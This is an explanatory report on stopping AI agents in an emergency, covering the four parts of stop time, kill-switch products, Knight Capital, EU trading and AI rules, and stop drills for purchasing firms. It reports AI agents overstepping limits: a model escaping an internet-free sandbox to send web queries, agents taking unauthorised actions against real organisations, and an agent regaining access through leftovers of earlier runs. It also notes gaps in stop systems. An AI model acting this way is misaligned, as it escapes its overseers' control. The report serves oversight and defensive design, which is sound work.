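- The delivery company has accounted for its own bookings and for any work it passed to others.
- The firm's list includes every place where the authority could have had an effect.

If the reports also show that nobody spent anything with the token, the firm can count on the whole $44,600 its records show as unspent. If the delivery company still hasn't replied, the verdict at 11:05 is "cannot tell". Nobody can use the token any more, but the delivery company's agent could have sent a haulier a request at 10:58 that the haulier won't process until the afternoon.

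## Emergency stops in organisations: timing, drills and legal requirements

In the invented example, the clock starts at 10:00, when someone at the firm has already noticed the suspicious supplier and decided to act. The $15,000 transfer had left two minutes earlier. If the same person had decided at 9:55, the firm could probably have kept that money. The speed of a stop therefore depends on people as well as software. The total time has four parts:

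$$T = t_{detect} + t_{decide} + t_{deliver} + t_{effect}$$

Detection runs from the first wrong action to an alert, and decision runs from the alert to a stop order. Delivery lasts until the order has reached every component that has to act on it, and the final part ends when those components are rejecting further actions. Vendors usually quote times for the last two parts, which tend to be the shortest.

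### A stop that took two and a half hours

A failed stop at OpenAI has unusually detailed timings. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) dates the incident to September 20, when a model in training that was not supposed to have internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. The incident did little harm. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries* reports that one question was "What is the capital of France".

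According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring software flagged the breach in 15 minutes. Hindustan Times reports that a human reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued until someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI saying the failure led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

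Acknowledging an alert shows only that somebody has seen it. If the reviewer expects the software to stop the run and it doesn't, there may be nobody working on the problem. At the $400 a minute in the earlier token example, the run would use up the firm's whole $60,000 authorisation in two and a half hours.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system OpenAI announced on November 9. Each research job gets an ID from a central service. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with the service whether the job may continue. To stop the job, a monitoring system sends the job's ID to the service, which then refuses all the job's further requests. If the service fails, no job receives output.

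OpenAI says the model may keep producing output for a job for up to 35 seconds after the service receives a stop order. The delay comes from a cache, which presumably lets the software briefly reuse a recent permission instead of checking again. A service that accepts a self-contained token after its issuer has revoked it has the same weakness, usually for longer. OpenAI says it is trying to reduce its own delay to zero.

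Eliminating those 35 seconds would matter much less than shortening the other parts. The table applies Control Room's limit to the September timings.

| Case | Detection | Decision | Delivery and effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 15 minutes | About 2.5 hours, including the failed automatic stop | Included in the previous figure | About 2 hours 45 minutes |
| Control Room, with a stop order when the reviewer acknowledged the alert | 15 minutes | 3 minutes | Up to 35 seconds | Under 19 minutes |
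| Control Room, with a decision after 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | Up to 35 seconds | Under 46 minutes |

The 30 minutes in the last row come from OpenAI's rule for its most severe alerts. Staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. This default is sensible because staff pause the activity if they are still unsure. Half an hour is too long for payments, so a firm might hold new payments as soon as the alert arrives and use the 30 minutes to decide whether to release them.

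AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, had an incident on July 28 during a test of agents' hacking skills. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers and contained the incident within roughly an hour. The institute later found that agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. The hour covers deciding to stop the agents, delivering the stop order and the order taking effect, but not the time the agents had been active before anyone noticed.

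### What the stop systems leave running

Control Room covers OpenAI's research systems, and the company has separate ways to take down the models it serves to customers. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that a stopped job's program may keep running, although it can't get more model output. It adds that OpenAI has not published independent test results or figures on how often it has used the system or how many false alarms have stopped a job.

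A purchasing firm could copy the design, and it would stop the $9,000 draft because the ordering agent could no longer decide to send it. It would not stop the $12,000 payment in the queue, because the program that sends the payment at 10:05 doesn't need a language model. It also would not stop the outside delivery agent, which uses a model that another company pays for. The firm's agents would be unable to help with cancellations, so ordinary software or a person would have to send them.

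The security company CrowdStrike sells a stop control, the AI Kill Switch, that acts on an agent's connections and the computer it runs on. CrowdStrike announced it on November 3, as reported in The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents*. According to CrowdStrike's press release, the product stops the agent from executing, prevents it from restarting on the chosen computers, and cuts off its access to the customer's network. An administrator has to trigger the stop, and the product logs each action.

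For now, CrowdStrike's product stops the agent at a gateway that the agent's traffic passes through. The company says only that stopping it on the computer itself will come "soon". An agent that doesn't use the gateway may continue until someone cuts its network access. The block on restarting covers only the computers the administrator selects, so a copy elsewhere could still start.

The press release doesn't cover orders that an agent has already placed, which suppliers and banks will keep processing. In the example, CrowdStrike's product could stop the firm's own ordering agent but not the delivery company's.

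Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga raises another objection in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, saying that the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop and proving afterwards what it did. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* describes a rival product from Trust3 AI that can disable an agent without waiting for a person if the agent's security score falls below a set level. This removes the time a person would take to decide, but the stop then depends on the score being right. An agent that pays a fraudulent supplier within its permitted budget might still score well.

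### How fast firms say they can stop an agent

Surveys suggest that most firms would need hours to stop a rogue agent. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a survey of security chiefs, found that 26% could revoke a rogue agent's access within minutes and 5% couldn't identify or stop one at all. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports a survey in which 32% of enterprises could automatically detect and contain an agent's out-of-scope action within minutes, and 55% needed hours.

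Even the faster answers may be too optimistic. A security chief who can disable an agent's account in two minutes could truthfully claim to revoke its access within minutes, even if three booking sites still hold a card number the agent gave them. The answers are also the firms' own estimates, and a firm that has never tried to stop its agents doesn't really know how long it would take. Okta sells identity software, so it benefits from findings that make firms worry about access.

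### Knight Capital, August 2012

Stock trading has the longest record of using software that spends large sums faster than people can follow. The best-known failure of such software happened at Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission explained what went wrong in its 2013 order against the firm.

Knight had a program that took customers' orders and split them into smaller orders for the stock exchanges. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the program's eight servers, except for one that a technician missed. The new code reused a marker that had once switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg was supposed to keep a count of the small orders and stop sending them once they added up to the customer's order, but Knight had disconnected that count in 2005.

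When the market opened at 9:30 on August 1, marked orders reached the eighth server and switched on Power Peg, which kept sending small orders without end. Knight's staff didn't know the cause, but guessed that the new code was at fault and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers still contained Power Peg, so the marked orders now switched it on across all eight.

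Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then, in trying to fill 212 customer orders, it had made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The Commission fined it $12 million.

Knight could have caught the problem before the market opened. From about 8:01 that morning, its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error with Power Peg, but Knight hadn't designed those emails as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. One account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to the software that sent orders, so exceeding it had no effect.

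The staff were also trying to diagnose the fault while the program was still trading, and Knight had no adequate written procedure for doing otherwise. Blocking all orders first would have lost some legitimate business but would have made a wrong guess harmless. A firm should likewise block a purchasing agent's orders before anyone changes its software, because restoring last month's version after a bad order might also restore a timer or a saved supplier that the firm had since removed.

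### The EU's rule on unexecuted orders

EU law requires firms that trade by algorithm to have an emergency stop. Under Article 12 of Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue it is connected to. This includes orders from individual traders, trading desks and clients.

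The firm must be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so that it can cancel orders selectively. Its compliance staff must either have direct access to the stop or be able at all times to reach someone who does. A companion regulation requires venues to be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders when the member asks, so a firm whose own systems have failed can still get its orders cancelled.

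Executed trades fall outside the rule because they involve someone else. Once a firm's order to buy 1,000 shares is matched with another trader's order to sell, the two have a contract, and the seller may already have used the money to buy something else. If firms could cancel completed trades at will, nobody could rely on a price. EU law lets the trading venue, but not the firm, cancel or correct a trade in exceptional cases. US exchanges have similar powers, and after Knight's failure they cancelled trades only in the six stocks whose prices had moved most. Knight had to honour its other trades and sell the shares at a loss.

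The dividing line matches the commit point in a purchasing chain, and a purchasing firm could usefully copy the requirement to label every order with the agent and authority behind it. But the comparison is too optimistic in several ways:

- A trading firm is connected to a known set of venues, which all accept standard cancel messages and answer in a fraction of a second. A purchasing chain can add a haulier that the buyer has never heard of, and the haulier's cancellation procedure may be a telephone number.
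- The law requires a trading venue to cancel on request. A supplier has no such duty unless its contract creates one.
- Cancelling an unexecuted share order is usually free or nearly so, whereas cancelling the delivery in the example costs $400.
- A trader who has bought the wrong shares can normally sell them within minutes, even if at a loss. A buyer of made-to-measure desks may find nobody who wants them.

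Purchasing is easier to stop in one respect, because many purchases take days to complete. A person who acts an hour late can often still stop the delivery.

### What official guidance asks for

On August 20, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice for organisations using AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes it as interim advice that formal guidance will replace. DIGIT reports that, for higher-risk uses, the NCSC recommends making named people or groups responsible for what agents do, monitoring agents in real time for concerning behaviour, and having the means to halt them rapidly. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* adds that organisations should identify likely failures in advance, and log and audit agents' activity as part of their security work.

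The NCSC's emergency controls, which include cutting agents off from the network and from the computers running their models, act on the organisation's side and don't stop a payment that a bank has accepted. Cutting the network also blocks the agent's cancel requests, so a purchasing firm should leave a separate route open for those, preferably one that only ordinary software or a person can use.

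Earlier joint guidance from the NCSC and agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand advises organisations to decide before deployment who has the authority to shut an agent down, according to CyberMaterial. OpenAI's September delay shows why this matters, because the reviewer had the alert within minutes but staff were unsure whether the run was supposed to stop.

### Laws and proposals

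Most legal measures on stopping AI concern the developer's model or the AI system itself. The table compares them with the trading rule.

| Measure | Whom it covers | Status in December 2026 | Does it reach actions already handed to others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Developers of the most powerful AI systems | A bill introduced in July; it lapses on January 3, 2027 unless enacted by then | No |
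| California's executive order | A panel of experts that will advise the state | Issued in September; creates no duty for firms to install a stop | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Applies from December 2, 2027 to the uses the Act lists, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products | No |
| EU trading rule, Article 12 | Firms that trade by algorithm | In force since 2018 | Yes, if the order is at a trading venue and unexecuted |

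US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* reports that the bill would require developers to keep the technical ability to halt their systems, and also mentions a Senate bill from September with an "emergency button". The House bill was still before Congress in August, Forkast reported. Bills that haven't become law by the end of a Congress must be reintroduced in the next one.

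If the bill passed, the duty would fall on a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, not on the firm whose agent is spending money. Halting a model for everyone because one buyer has found a suspicious invoice would be disproportionate, and would also stop the agents that other firms were using to cancel orders. IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the business's own head of technology gets to trigger the stop when a business uses AI inside a vendor's software. For purchasing, the business needs at least the power to stop its own agents, because it knows which orders it no longer wants.

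California's panel has to consider an emergency stop for advanced AI. The order also calls for recommendations on independent checks that such stops work, according to Gulf News. These checks could be the more useful part of the order for buyers, who currently have only a vendor's claims about how fast its product acts.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them, including, where appropriate, through a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. The duty was due to apply to most high-risk systems in August 2026, but the EU's "digital omnibus" postponed it. Most purchasing agents would fall outside Article 14 anyway, because the Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, but not ordinary business purchasing. Article 14 applies to the system itself and doesn't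 require a bank or supplier to cancel anything, though someone could argue that a system it covers isn't in a safe state while its payments are still going out.

### A stop drill for a team of agents

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes that agents get no access to an organisation's systems until they have passed a "stand-down drill". In the drill, the organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that it has stopped all activity and can no longer access systems. The article says agents must be tested as a team, because separate tests can miss what they do together.

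For a purchasing chain, the second check has to cover what the agents have left with others. A firm could set up a practice authority to spend a few hundred dollars and plant the same kinds of item as in the invented example: an unsent draft, a queued payment, a card authorisation at a cooperative merchant, a delivery booking that the firm can cancel cheaply, and a token held by an outside agent. It should add a timer that will place an order the next morning, and some real work for a second department. Whoever runs the drill keeps the list of planted items hidden from the people who respond to the alert.

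The drill should begin with a planted fault, such as an invoice with a changed bank account, so that it also tests detection. If it begins with an announcement, the firm will measure only the last two parts of the delay.

Anyone on the purchasing team's duty rota should be able to order a stop without asking permission, because a mistaken stop usually causes a few hours' delay, while a late one may lose the money. Restarting should need two people, including one who wasn't involved in the stop. At least one drill should take place when the usual person is on holiday, to test whether the deputy knows the procedure and can get through the bank's security check.

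The firm should time each of the four parts separately, since a slow supplier or an absent manager could each produce the same 40-minute total. It should also record the number and value of planted actions that took effect after the stop order, how much of the second department's work the stop interrupted, and how long it took to account for every item.

**What counts as failure.** Some late actions are unavoidable, such as an instant payment that left a second before the order. The following results should count as failures even if the practice chain lost no money:

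- Nobody with authority to order a stop responds within the agreed time.
- A planted action takes effect after someone has reported that everything has stopped.
- The stop blocks the second department's orders.
- The firm can no longer cancel the delivery, because it withdrew the only credential that could do so.
- The timer places its order the next morning.
- A provider misses the deadline in its contract for stopping work or reporting on it.

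If the firm honestly reports that it can't tell whether a provider has stopped, its staff have done their job. The firm still has to fix the problem, either by getting better evidence from that provider or by giving the provider less to spend.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in the July 2026 incident, an agent in a separate run regained access by using what earlier agents had left behind. A drill should therefore also start new agents after the halt and check that they can't resume the old work.

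A few successful drills are only weak evidence that an emergency stop is reliable. If a firm runs 20 drills and all succeed, it can be reasonably confident only that the true failure rate is below about 14%, because a stop that failed 14% of the time would still pass all 20 drills about one time in 20 ($0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$). At one drill every three months, running 20 would take five years.

A better plan is to automate the technical part. Software could create a practice order every night, cancel it and check that the gate refuses it, which would give several hundred results a year. Organisations could then run full drills with people every few months and after any major change to the agents or the payment software, since Knight's fault came from an update only a few days old.

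A firm that fails a drill may be able to keep purchasing while it fixes the problem if it lowers its agents' combined spending limit to match the time the drill took. If the stop took 40 minutes from the planted fault to the last refusal, and the firm can afford to lose $2,000, the limit should be $50 a minute.
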